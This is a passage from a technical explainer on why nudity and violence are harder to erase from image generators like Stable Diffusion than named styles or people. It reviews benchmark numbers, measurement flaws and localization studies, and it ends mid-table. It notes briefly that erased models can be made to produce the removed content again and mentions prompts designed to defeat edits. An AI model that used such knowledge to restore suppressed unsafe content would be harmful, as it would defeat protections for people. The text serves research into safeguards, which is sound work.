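# Why nudity and violence resist localized erasure in image generators more than named styles and identities

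## What does it mean to erase a concept from part of an image generator?

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. Concept erasure means changing a trained model, or how it samples pictures, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as one painter's style, one actor's face, nudity or violence. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) note in their survey, *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, that interest in the technique has grown since 2023. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, came out in 2022, and anyone can download its weights (the learned numbers that make up the network).

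In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that existing methods work well on a cartoon character such as Pikachu or a celebrity such as Elon Musk, but worse on "sexual" or "violent" content. The difference is most puzzling for methods that change only a few layers or neurons, since it is not obvious why an edit that small can remove a painter's style when a similar one fails on nudity. Any explanation has to start with how the model makes a picture.

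### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, has three main parts: a text encoder, a denoising network and an image decoder. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that researchers designed and tested most erasure methods on models of that generation. The example here is the prompt "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars", which CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* uses to demonstrate the model family.

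The text encoder is CLIP, a network already trained to match images with captions. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each a vector. A stack of transformer blocks then adds information from other tokens to each vector, so the vector for "horse" also depends on the words around it.

The picture begins as random noise. To save computation, the model works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which is eight times smaller in each direction. A 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell. The denoising network, here a U-Net (a network that shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it again), receives the noisy grid and predicts the noise in it. The sampler removes some of that noise and feeds the result back into the network. CompVis used 50 rounds of this in its evaluations. After the last round, the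 decoder turns the latent into pixels.

The prompt acts on the picture through cross-attention layers inside the U-Net. Each cell of the grid yields a query vector $q$. Each token vector $c_i$ yields a key $k_i = W_k c_i$ and a value $v_i = W_v c_i$, where $W_k$ and $W_v$ are learned matrices. The layer compares the query with every key and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It then gives the cell the weighted average of the values:

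$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the matrix of stacked keys and $d$ is the dimension of each key. A cell whose query matches the key for "horse" receives mostly the value for "horse". $W_k$ and $W_v$ are the only matrices in the layer that act on the text, so erasure methods often target them.

Self-attention layers do the same arithmetic, but their queries, keys and values all come from the image grid, so they take no text as input. Once the outline of a horse has begun to form, these layers can develop it using the image alone. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) found in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that self-attention contributed to the features of a car whether or not the prompt contained the word "car".

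One more ingredient, classifier-free guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At every step the network runs twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler combines the two noise predictions:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z_t, c) = \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$. The bracket holds the difference the prompt makes, and the guidance scale $\alpha$ multiplies it. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction. With $\alpha = 7.5$, a common setting, the sampler uses 7.5 times the prompted prediction minus 6.5 times the unprompted one. Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They wrote it as $(1+w)$ times the prompted prediction minus $w$ times the unprompted one,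 which is equivalent, with $\alpha = 1 + w$. They also found that stronger guidance improves individual pictures but reduces the variety among them. The network can handle an empty prompt only because its training included images without captions. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the developers dropped the text 10 percent of the time.

If the bracket in the formula measures what a concept adds, subtracting it steers the picture away from that concept. Several erasure methods use some form of this subtraction.

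Many newer generators use a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net, which changes how text enters the model. In a U-Net, text influences the image through cross-attention, but the image doesn't influence the text. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains that the multimodal transformer puts text tokens and image patches into one sequence, where they all attend to one another. The text vectors therefore change as the image develops and come to carry information about it. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX work this way. Some of their blocks are "dual-stream", with separate weights for text and image, while "single-stream" blocks use the same weights for both.

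Erasure methods depend on the model's architecture. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layer, so methods that edit one have no direct counterpart there, as *EraseAnything++* (2026) points out. The problem is worse in Z-Image, a purely single-stream model. *Z-Erase* (2026) reports that fine-tuning methods built for Stable Diffusion or FLUX made its image generation collapse altogether, and attributes this to the fact that suppressing the text also disturbs the image tokens that share the same attention. Some of the division of labor between keys and values does survive in FLUX. When *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) swapped keys between a cat prompt and a dog prompt, the picture changed little, but swapping values turned the cat into a dog. Still, a finding about where a concept sits in Stable Diffusion 1.4 needs fresh evidence before anyone applies it to FLUX.

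### Why developers change the model itself

The simplest safeguard is a filter on the output. The original Stable Diffusion release included one that returned a black image whenever it detected unsafe content. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep such a filter in place, but once the code and weights are public, anyone who runs the model can turn the filter off.

Developers can instead filter the training data and retrain the model, but this takes far more computation than erasure. According to Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, the retraining that produced Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours. Erasure also changes the model's weights, so every copy of the file includes the change. Black Forest Labs (2026), the developer of FLUX, says it filters the data before training and also fine-tunes the model afterwards by "suppressing certain concepts".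 However, researchers have repeatedly shown that erased models can be made to produce the content again.

Concept erasure also differs from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples, such as one person's photographs after a privacy request. Erasure targets a concept the model may have learned from millions of images that nobody has listed, and it only has to stop that concept from appearing in the model's output.

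Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort the methods into three families:

- Fine-tuning trains the network further until its response to the unwanted concept matches its old response to a harmless one, so that "Van Gogh" gives what "artist" used to give.
- Closed-form editing reaches a similar end without training, by solving a single equation for new weights, usually the key and value matrices of cross-attention.
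- Intervention at sampling time leaves the weights alone and changes the generation process, for example by guiding each denoising step away from the concept.

Methods in the last family share the filter's weakness: whoever holds the weights can leave the intervention out.

The closed-form family shows most plainly what an edit asks of the network. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, choose a new matrix $W$ to minimize

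$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

The set $E$ holds the text vectors of the concepts to erase, and $v_i^*$ is the output each should give after the edit. The set $P$ holds the concepts to preserve, whose outputs should stay the same. The problem has an exact solution that takes less than a minute to compute, but someone still has to choose $v_i^*$. For a painter, the authors use the old output for "art". For nudity, they use the output for an empty prompt. A painter belongs to an obvious wider category that can replace the painter, but it is much less clear what should replace nudity.

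### Two meanings of "local"

Localized erasure changes only a small, identified part of the network. The size and location of that part vary considerably, and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) lists the current range. At the fine end, ConceptPrune scores individual weights by comparing their contributions with and without the concept in the prompt, then removes the selected ones. NeurErase switches off neurons in the value projections of cross-attention during the early denoising steps. Coarser methods update selected modules of the text encoder or fine-tune particular blocks of a diffusion transformer. SDErasure selects generation steps instead of network components, looking for the steps that matter most to the concept's appearance.

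In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) change only the first block of the text encoder. Their method, HiRM, adjusts that block until the encoder's final output for the unwanted concept points in a different direction. Because the denoising network is unchanged, they could use the edited encoder in FLUX without further training.

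Lee, Lim and Chun (2025) use "localized" differently in a paper published a year earlier under an almost identical title, *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They define localized concept erasure as removing a concept from the region of the picture where it appears while leaving the other regions intact. A typical test is a portrait of two celebrities from which only one should disappear. They acknowledge that artistic styles fit this definition awkwardly, because a style is not confined to any particular region.

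An erasure method can be local in the image without being local in the network. The method in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) first rewrites the key and value projections of cross-attention throughout the U-Net, then removes leftover traces of the concept only in the image regions where it finds them.

Confusing the two meanings of "local" can reverse how a result is read. *SACE* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested erasure on Infinity-8B, a model that builds a picture from coarse to fine scales instead of denoising it. The paper's results table labels nudity "local" and Van Gogh "global, abstract". These labels make sense as descriptions of pictures, because bare skin occupies part of the frame and brushwork covers all of it. A reader who took them to describe the network would conclude that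 nudity sits in a few components and Van Gogh in many, which is the opposite of what the difficulty of erasing nudity with small edits would suggest.

The meaning of "abstract" also varies between papers. In *Unified Concept Editing*, artistic style is the standard example of an abstract concept, while the HiRM paper calls nudity more abstract than styles or objects because it often emerges from a combination of cues, such as posture and the amount of exposed skin. So neither word can be assumed to mean the same thing in different papers.

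### Named, broad and composed concepts

A named concept is one that people normally prompt for by a single name, such as an artist, a celebrity or a cartoon character. A broad concept, such as violence, has many visual forms and can be worded in many ways. Cai and colleagues illustrate violence with bloodshed, gunfights and riots, which have little in common visually.

A composed concept is one that a model can produce by combining other concepts it knows, called its constituents. For example, a model can draw an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, though no photograph of that scene exists, because it has learned astronauts, horses and Mars separately. Constituents are usually harmless by themselves. One reason Black Forest Labs gives for filtering training data is that users might combine lawful features into an unlawful composite.

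Breadth and composition are separate properties. The astronaut on horseback is composed but narrow. "Flower" is broad, since it covers roses, camellias and alpine sea holly, but a model that had lost every flower probably could not assemble a convincing one from what remained. Nudity is broad, and it may also be composed, depending on what a given model can do with the parts it keeps. This is hard to determine by inspection for Stable Diffusion, because its training data contained adult material and the model could have learned nudity directly.

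The two properties require different remedies. If nudity survives an edit only because the concept is broad, a more thorough edit that covers more wordings and kinds of image should eventually succeed. If the model can also rebuild nudity from bodies, skin and poses, removing it completely may mean damaging concepts that everyone wants to keep.

Most of the evidence comes from one set of prompts, I2P, and two automatic classifiers, NudeNet and Q16. I2P contains 4,703 real user prompts that often yield inappropriate images. Many are implicit prompts, which lead to such content without naming it. NudeNet detects and labels exposed body parts, though it sometimes mistakes harmless anatomy for nudity. Q16 classifies images as inappropriate or not in a broader sense, so researchers can apply it to violence, self-harm and hate as well as sexual content.

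## Are nudity and violence really harder to remove?

Most papers on erasure test a few concepts with their own prompts and detectors, so results for nudity in one paper are hard to compare with results for Van Gogh in another. *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested ten methods on the same six categories, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. It classes nudity and "harm" as general concepts, and celebrities, copyrighted characters, objects and art styles as specific ones. Harm covers violence, suicide, hate, harassment, suffering, humiliation and blood. The paper concludes that general concepts are harder to remove. Its numbers support this for harm, but only partly for nudity.

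For the specific categories, the researchers picked five concepts in each, edited a separate copy of the model for every concept, and wrote prompts from templates that contain the concept's name. For harm and nudity, they took prompts from existing collections, including I2P, and kept those that had produced the content in at least four of five trial images. That left 991 prompts for harm and 1,539 for nudity. They used Q16 to detect harm, NudeNet to detect nudity, a face-recognition network to identify celebrities, and two classifiers trained for the purpose to identify characters and objects.

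The table shows the exact detection rates from the supplement to *Six-CD*, which are the percentages of images in which the detector still found the concept. It omits styles, which have no detection rate. ESD is the fine-tuning method from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, and UCE is the closed-form method from *Unified Concept Editing*. The negative prompt, SLD and SEGA intervene at sampling time, and the other five methods change the model's weights.

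| Method | Harm | Nudity | Celebrities | Characters | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 77 | 81 | 94 | 97 | 93 |
| ESD | 51 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| UCE | 54 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| MACE | 27 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| SDD | 20 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 17 |
| Negative prompt | 45 | 21 | 24 | 18 | 45 |
| SLD | 31 | 42 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| SPM | 77 | 80 | 4 | 12 | 50 |
| FMN | 72 | 80 | 31 | 14 | 70 |
| EMCID | 77 | 81 | 34 | 29 | 62 |
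| SEGA | 17 | 54 | 87 | 93 | 89 |

Eight of the ten methods did worst on harm or nudity. ESD, UCE and SLD removed nearly all the celebrities and left at most 10 percent of characters and objects, but none of them came close to that on harm. SDD did worst on celebrities, and only slightly better on harm. SEGA, by contrast, cut harm from 77 to 17 percent but left about nine in ten of the celebrities, characters and objects, so harm can be suppressed in principle.

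Having a name evidently isn't enough to make a concept easy to erase. An object has one name but can look many different ways, and after erasure with SPM, FMN and EMCID, objects still appeared in at least half of the images, far more often than characters did.

The paper's main text says that ESD and MACE still leave about 55 percent harmful images, but the supplement reports 51 percent for ESD and only 27 percent for MACE. UCE, at 54 percent, fits the claim much better, so the main text probably names MACE where it should name UCE.

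The other slip could turn the results upside down. One table in the main paper carries the caption "percentage of removed unwanted concepts", and the formula given for it is

$$p_{\text{rm}} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{after}}}{n_{\text{before}}}$$

where the two counts are images that contain the concept after and before erasure. On that reading SPM removed 99.9 percent of harm. But SPM left harm in 77 percent of images, the same rate as the unedited model. The 99.9 has to be the share that remained, $n_{\text{after}}/n_{\text{before}}$. Other entries agree with this. The table gives ESD 67.3 for harm, and the supplement's rates give 51/77, or 66 percent. For SDD on nudity the table has 4.2 and the supplement implies 4.6. The one large mismatch is SLD on nudity, where the table has 16 and the supplement implies 51.

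ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD all removed a larger share of the nudity than of the harm, a difference that a single figure for "unsafe content" would hide. ESD left 15 percent of the original nudity but 66 percent of the harm. The shares were 13 and 70 percent for UCE, 5 and 35 for MACE, and 5 and 26 for SDD. All four methods removed at least 85 percent of the nudity, but none removed more than 74 percent of the harm.

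Ren and colleagues also checked whether methods that do well in one category do well in the others. Across the ten methods, celebrities and characters correlated at 0.94, and every pair of specific categories correlated above 0.59. Harm and nudity correlated at 0.65. They infer that designers should consider general and specific concepts separately. But ten methods is a small sample, and SEGA's reversed profile strongly affects the correlations. Recalculating from the published rates without SEGA lowers the figure for celebrities and characters to about 0.73 and raises the one for harm and nudity to about 0.83. The results still support the weaker claim that methods that barely reduce nudity (SPM, FMN, EMCID) also barely reduce harm, but success on nudity doesn't guarantee success on harm.

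The pattern also depends on the model. The supplement to *Six-CD* reports results for five methods on Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer. The methods again reduced harm very little, from 64 percent to between 47 and 64 percent. The unedited model produced nudity for only 17 percent of the prompts, and the edited versions for 7 to 18 percent. Characters had almost vanished from the older model, but here they survived in every image with ESD and SPM and in 96 percent with SLD. So the named concepts lost much of their advantage on Stable Diffusion 3, perhaps because these methods fit the new architecture poorly.

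### Separating nudity, violence and horror

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) checked this with different prompts in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*. They tested seven unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ten celebrities, ten characters, ten artists' styles and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing content). A language model wrote about 10,000 prompts per concept. The unedited model produced the target at a similar rate in all four categories, 63 to 68 percent of images.

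Averaged over the seven methods, the celebrity remained in 2 percent of images after erasure, the character in 14 percent, the style in 22 percent and the unsafe content in 38 percent. This is the expected order, but the style result is closer to unsafe content than to the celebrity. With AC, which trains the model to treat the target as a harmless substitute, the style remained in 41 percent of images and the unsafe content in 44 percent. UCE, which is among the more localized methods here because it edits only cross-attention, had the widest spread. The celebrity remained in 0.1 percent of its images, the character in 3 percent, the style in 36 percent and the unsafe content in 60 percent. The unedited model had produced unsafe content in 65 percent of images.

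For nudity alone, UCE made no difference, with 51 percent of images containing it both before and after the edit. In *Six-CD*, the same method removed 87 percent of the nudity from a nearly identical model. The two studies used different prompts, detectors and tasks. Moon and colleagues edited a separate model for each celebrity, character or style, but tried to remove nudity, violence and disturbing content together from a single model. They were therefore comparing the removal of one narrow concept with the removal of three broad ones at once.

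*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that erasing several themes together matters. It compares 13 methods and variants on Stable Diffusion 1.4, each run against nudity, violence and horror separately and then against all three at once. ESD-u, the variant of ESD that fine-tunes the U-Net outside its cross-attention layers, removed 64 percent of the nudity on I2P prompts when nudity was its only target, but only 6 percent of the unsafe images when it targeted all three themes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second also counts violence and horror, of which ESD-u removed only 18 and 2 percent when each was targeted separately. Even so, the drop is large enough to suggest that the gap in the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* is an upper estimate.

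The separate runs also cast doubt on the idea that violence is harder to remove than nudity. On I2P prompts, eight of the 13 methods removed a larger share of the violence than of the nudity, although for UCE the difference was under one percentage point. AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder against prompts designed to defeat the edit, removed 94 percent of violence and 72 percent of nudity. AC removed 79 percent of violence and 47 percent of nudity. ESD-u, MACE and three others removed a larger share of the nudity. Moon and colleagues found a similar split among their seven methods, with four removing a larger share of nudity and three a larger share of violence.

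Horror was usually the hardest of the three to remove. UCE removed 65 percent of both nudity and violence but only 5 percent of horror, and AdvUnlearn's rate fell to 45 percent for horror. Chen and colleagues suggest that nudity and violence involve concrete things such as body parts and blood, while horror often depends on mood, atmosphere and symbols. This may explain why harm was so hard to remove in *Six-CD*. To sort the prompts there, Ren and colleagues first took out everything that NudeNet recognized as nudity, then labeled as harm whatever Q16 flagged in the remainder. The harm category therefore probably contains a good deal of horror as well as violence. If so, gloomy and disturbing pictures may account for more of the difficulty than fights and weapons do.

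Broad concepts can still be suppressed. At its strongest setting, SLD removed 97 percent of nudity, 99 percent of violence and 90 percent of horror on I2P, though it somewhat reduced image quality. The methods that fine-tune weights varied much more across the three themes.

An earlier version of the study comes close to a controlled test of names against themes. In *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) included a "political" theme defined by the names of four American politicians: Trump, Hillary, Obama and Biden. They used the same prompts and classifier as for the other themes. Methods that need only text had their best overall results on the political theme. But the sample is small, because human annotators found political content in only about 3 percent of the I2P images.

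### How much of the gap is measurement?

A prompt containing a celebrity's name nearly always produces the celebrity, while a prompt for nudity or violence may produce that content only occasionally. Ren and colleagues define a prompt's effectiveness as $n/N$, the share of $N$ images from different random seeds that contain the unwanted content. They found that most I2P prompts have low effectiveness, especially for nudity.

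Take a prompt that yields nudity in one image out of five before erasure. Now suppose someone applies a useless edit, one that rearranges the picture without making nudity any less likely. The next five images are then a fresh draw, each with a 20 percent chance of nudity:

- With probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, none of the five contains nudity, and the formula gives a removal rate of 100 percent.
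- With probability $5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.41$, exactly one does, and the removal rate is zero.
- In the remaining 26 percent of cases, two or more do, and the removal rate is minus 100 percent or worse.

So an edit that does nothing looks perfect a third of the time. With a prompt of effectiveness 4/5, it would produce five clean images in a row by luck about once in 3,000 tries.

Averaging over many prompts cancels most of this luck, but weak prompts also distort the results in another way. If an edit halves the nudity on prompts that produce it one time in five, the share of nude images drops from 20 to 10 percent, while the same halving for a celebrity takes the rate from 94 to 47 percent. When a paper reports only the final rates, nudity will look almost solved and the celebrity barely touched. Weak prompts therefore tend to hide the difficulty of broad concepts, so they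 can't be the reason nudity and harm look hard in *Six-CD*. Ren and colleagues also compared the methods' results on their full prompt sets with those on the high-effectiveness subsets, and found correlations of 0.977 for harm and 0.984 for nudity.

Keeping only strong prompts also has a drawback. Every harm prompt in the subset had triggered Q16 in at least four of five trial images, yet the unedited model's rate in the main experiment was 77 percent, below that 80 percent threshold. Some prompts had presumably got in by luck. Others may have got in because Q16 consistently flags something harmless about them, such as a dark setting, which an edit aimed at violence would not remove.

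The choice of prompts can also change how well a method appears to work. Moon and colleagues compared their own prompts with I2P, scoring both with Q16. The unedited model produced unsafe images for 65 percent of their prompts and 34 percent of I2P's. With MACE, unsafe content fell to 53 percent of its original level on their prompts, but only to 81 percent on I2P. UCE increased unsafe content on I2P from 34 to 36 percent.

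Detectors are another source of error. Chen and colleagues had three experts label 8,015 images from the unedited model and compared several classifiers with the experts' majority vote. NudeNet agreed with the experts on nudity 81.8 percent of the time. Since the experts found nudity in only 16 percent of the images, a detector that never found any would have agreed 84 percent of the time. For horror, a classifier trained specifically on unsafe images caught 16 percent of the images the experts identified as horror, while a general visual question-answering model caught 95 percent. The researchers used the question-answering model for their results.

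In the earlier version of the study, that model also tended to label pictures with unclear faces as disturbing, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws many bad faces even without an edit. An edit that damages the image generator could therefore raise the horror count. This may partly explain why MACE, which did badly on image quality, produced about 15 percent more "horror" images on I2P after erasing horror than before.

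A detector that wrongly flags one clean image in ten will report a rate of about 10 percent even after perfect erasure. The *Six-CD* results give a rough upper limit on how much false alarms add. MACE and SDD brought NudeNet's rate down to 4 percent, and SEGA brought Q16's down to 17 percent, so false alarms alone can hardly explain why ESD and UCE still had harm rates over 50 percent. This isn't conclusive, because different edits replace the unwanted content with different things. Q16 won't flag a murder scene that has been turned into a meadow, but it may flag one that has been turned into an empty, badly lit alley, even though the murder is gone.

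Q16's breadth makes this worse. Moon and colleagues used it even for nudity, so an edit may still count as a failure if a nudity prompt then yields a clothed but bloodied figure. Celebrity erasure is held to a looser standard, since an edit that turns one actor into another counts as a success under the face detector.

Style removal is hard to measure because whether an image shows a style is a matter of degree or opinion. *Six-CD* uses CLIP similarity, which scores how well a picture matches the style, not how often the style survives. The unedited model scored 0.314, compared with 0.249 after UCE and 0.224 after ESD. To put styles on the same chart as the other categories, Ren and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the lowest became zero and the highest became one. A zero on that chart therefore doesn't show that a style disappeared. They acknowledge the style measure as a limitation,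 and *Six-CD* can't show that styles are easier to remove than nudity.

Moon and colleagues did measure a detection rate for styles, by giving a vision-language model three pictures from the unedited model and asking whether a new picture showed the same style. In a test on images with known styles, this judge recognized 82.5 percent of the true cases and raised false alarms in 4.7 percent of the others. After erasure with RECELER, a method that adds a small trained module to the network, the judge detected the erased style in 3.8 percent of images, which is below its false-alarm rate. For unsafe content, the rate after erasure with RECELER was 27 percent.

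The newest results make the gap for nudity look smaller still. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed in *VisualErase* that NudeNet often classifies censored or non-explicit pictures as nude, so they replaced it with a vision-language model that checks for recognizable explicit nudity. Before erasure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity in 36 percent of images and the Van Gogh style in 76 percent, on ordinary prompts for each concept. The table shows the percentages after erasure.

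| Method | Nudity | Van Gogh style |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 36 | 76 |
| ESD | 2.5 | 2 |
| MACE | 0 | 4 |
| RECE | 0.8 | 18 |
| FMN | 34 | 10 |

Only FMN shows the expected gap. MACE and RECE left less nudity than Van Gogh style, even allowing for the lower starting rate. Taylor Swift, the celebrity in the study, was not always easy to erase either, since ESD left a match in 38 percent of images. The face detector also makes mistakes. In stress tests of their own method, Xiang and colleagues found eight images that it had matched to Swift but that bore no recognizable likeness to her. Some of the nudity that earlier papers counted as surviving was probably never there, though Xiang and colleagues' judge uses a narrower definition of nudity than NudeNet. They tested only one painter and one singer, and they did not test violence.

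## Where in the model do named styles and people sit?

An edit to a few layers can remove a concept only if those layers strongly affect whether it appears. Since 2023, researchers have looked for such layers by interfering with the network as it generates an image and checking whether a style, object or person appears or disappears. They have mostly studied artists, well-known characters and public figures, so there is less evidence about nudity and violence.

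### Restoring one layer at a time

The first of these searches used causal tracing, a technique that had already located factual knowledge in language models. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. It compares three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model draws a caption such as "airplane in the style of van gogh" as usual, and the researchers record what each layer outputs.
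2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "van gogh", and the style disappears.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays in, but at every denoising step they overwrite one layer's output with its output from the clean run. If the style comes back, they call that layer a causal state for style.

They divided the U-Net into 70 layers and repeated this for each one. They judged whether the style had returned by measuring the CLIP similarity between picture and caption, with a cutoff based on human ratings of ten captions per attribute. The 560 style captions combined 80 everyday objects with seven styles, including Monet, Picasso and baroque. They used other captions to test objects, colors and actions. No caption included a particular person, nudity or violence.

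Causal states were spread across the U-Net, most densely in the half that scales the image grid back up, and their positions depended on the attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back styles but not objects, colors or actions, while restoring the cross-attention layer in the middle of the network brought back only actions.

Text enters this U-Net only through cross-attention, yet Basu and colleagues found most of the causal states in self-attention layers and ResNet blocks, which process the image grid without any text. The design of the test probably explains much of this, because a ResNet block's output from the clean run contains whatever the network has drawn so far, including what earlier cross-attention layers contributed. Restoring one cross-attention layer puts back only that layer's contribution, and the corrupted words still reach the other 15 cross-attention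 layers.

Causal tracing can show that a layer is enough to bring a style back, but it doesn't show that the style depends on that layer. If three layers can each restore Van Gogh's style, editing one leaves two that still can. This made the U-Net look unpromising for a localized edit.

The result was much simpler in the text encoder, where only one of the 24 layers was a causal state. For all four attributes, it was the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject (the end of "gogh" in "van gogh"). In CLIP's encoder, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of a name is the first that can combine the whole name. The corrupted words also pass through this layer first, which may partly explain why restoring it works so well. The larger CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 had its causal state in the same place.

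To check the finding, the researchers edited a single matrix in that layer. The edit removed styles and objects, while the same edit in any of the 11 later self-attention layers changed almost nothing. Editing the earlier layer also worked on people, at least when the prompt gave their office. Before the edit, the prompt "President of the United States" produced pictures of Donald Trump. The edit lowered the pictures' CLIP similarity to Trump as president from 0.28 to 0.23 and raised their similarity to Joe Biden as president from 0.22 to 0.29.

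### Withholding the name from a few layers

The single causal state did not appear in the text encoders of two newer generators. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on SD-XL, which combines two CLIP-type text encoders, and on DeepFloyd, which uses a different kind of encoder called T5. About 5 percent of the layers in SD-XL's U-Net were causal, and no layers stood out in DeepFloyd's.

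They therefore reversed the test, keeping the name everywhere except in a few cross-attention layers instead of corrupting it everywhere and restoring one layer. Most layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while the selected ones receive a neutral prompt, "a painting". If the image lacks Van Gogh's style, the selected layers control that style. This test is called a prompt intervention.

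The LocoGen search slides a window of $m$ adjacent layers along the network to find the smallest $m$ that works. In a model with 16 cross-attention layers, a window of two has 15 possible positions, compared with 120 possible pairs of layers. Testing only adjacent layers keeps the search short, but it can't find a style whose control is divided between distant layers.

For "facts", the selected layers receive the right answer instead of a neutral prompt. For example, the prompt might be "the British monarch", while the selected layers receive "Prince Charles". The intervention succeeds if the image shows Charles instead of the Queen. The table shows the first layer of the window that worked best.

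| Model | Cross-attention layers | Window | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 70 | 3 to 5 | 45 | 15 | 45 |

In SD-XL, three of the 70 layers controlled style. DeepFloyd is missing from the table because the right layers depended on the prompt. Its windows started at layer 12 for Van Gogh and 16 for Monet, and at layer 6 for the British monarch and 12 for the American president.

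OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from another generator, Midjourney. Because its control layers match those of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Basu and colleagues suggest that architecture matters more than training data. But fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so OpenJourney may have inherited the layer positions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar U-Net but a different text encoder, and its layers for objects and facts are in different positions.

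How much these layers control is another matter. Five people rated 132 pairs of pictures, one made normally and one with the intervention, on a scale from 1 (no change) to 5 (complete change). The headline result is that 93 percent of the ratings were above 1, but a rating of 2 is enough for that. The higher ratings differ sharply between attributes:

| Attribute | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|
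| Style | 38% | 14% |
| Objects | 62% | 39% |
| Facts | 87% | 59% |

Replacing a person through a few layers therefore worked far better than removing a painter's style. The sample is small, since the rating study tested only two facts, the British monarch and the American president. Still, the result agrees with Moon and colleagues' benchmark, where styles were also harder to remove than celebrities.

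The two layers that controlled Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, including layer 8 from the first table, also controlled Monet's. They are therefore where a request for a style takes effect, whoever the artist is. An edit there singles out one artist by the text vector for the artist's name. Named concepts may be easy to erase largely because that vector is distinctive, and less because each concept has its own location in the network.

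The researchers also tried to narrow a style down to specific neurons. They ranked the neurons in the control layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by how differently each responded with and without the artist's name in the prompt. Switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons during image generation weakened the style. Switching off more removed more of the style but also made the images worse, which the researchers attribute to neurons that also serve other visual features.

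### Diffusion transformers and the differences between artists

*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to three newer generators. PixArt-α has 28 transformer blocks, and SANA has 10 by the paper's count. Both take in text through cross-attention but use different text encoders. FLUX has 57 blocks.

Their method first gives each block a score, so it doesn't need to test every window. Because an attention layer adds up weighted value vectors, the researchers can measure one token's share of the sum separately. For text token $j$ and image token $i$, the attention contribution is

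$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\lVert \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{o} \right\rVert_2$$

The layer runs $H$ attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. In head $h$, $\text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}$ is the image token's attention weight on the text token, $v^{h}_{j}$ is the text token's value vector, and $W^{h}_{o}$ is the matrix that turns the head's result into part of the layer's output. The double bars denote the resulting vector's length. A word with a high attention weight can still contribute little if its value vector is short.

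The researchers took this quantity for the tokens that name the concept (such as "Albert Einstein") and averaged it over all image tokens, then over many prompts and random seeds. They ranked the blocks by this average and chose the top $K$. The score measures how much a word adds to the image but not what it adds, so they checked the chosen blocks with a prompt intervention. In FLUX the text vectors change from block to block, so they ran the model on both the original and the neutral prompt, and copied the neutral text vectors into the chosen blocks of the original prompt's run.

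They built a set of prompts called LOCK, with six categories and a neutral substitute for each:

| Category | Concepts | Neutral substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Artistic styles | 1,108 | "a painting" |
| Copyrighted characters | 31 | "a character" |
| Safety | 50 | "a person" |
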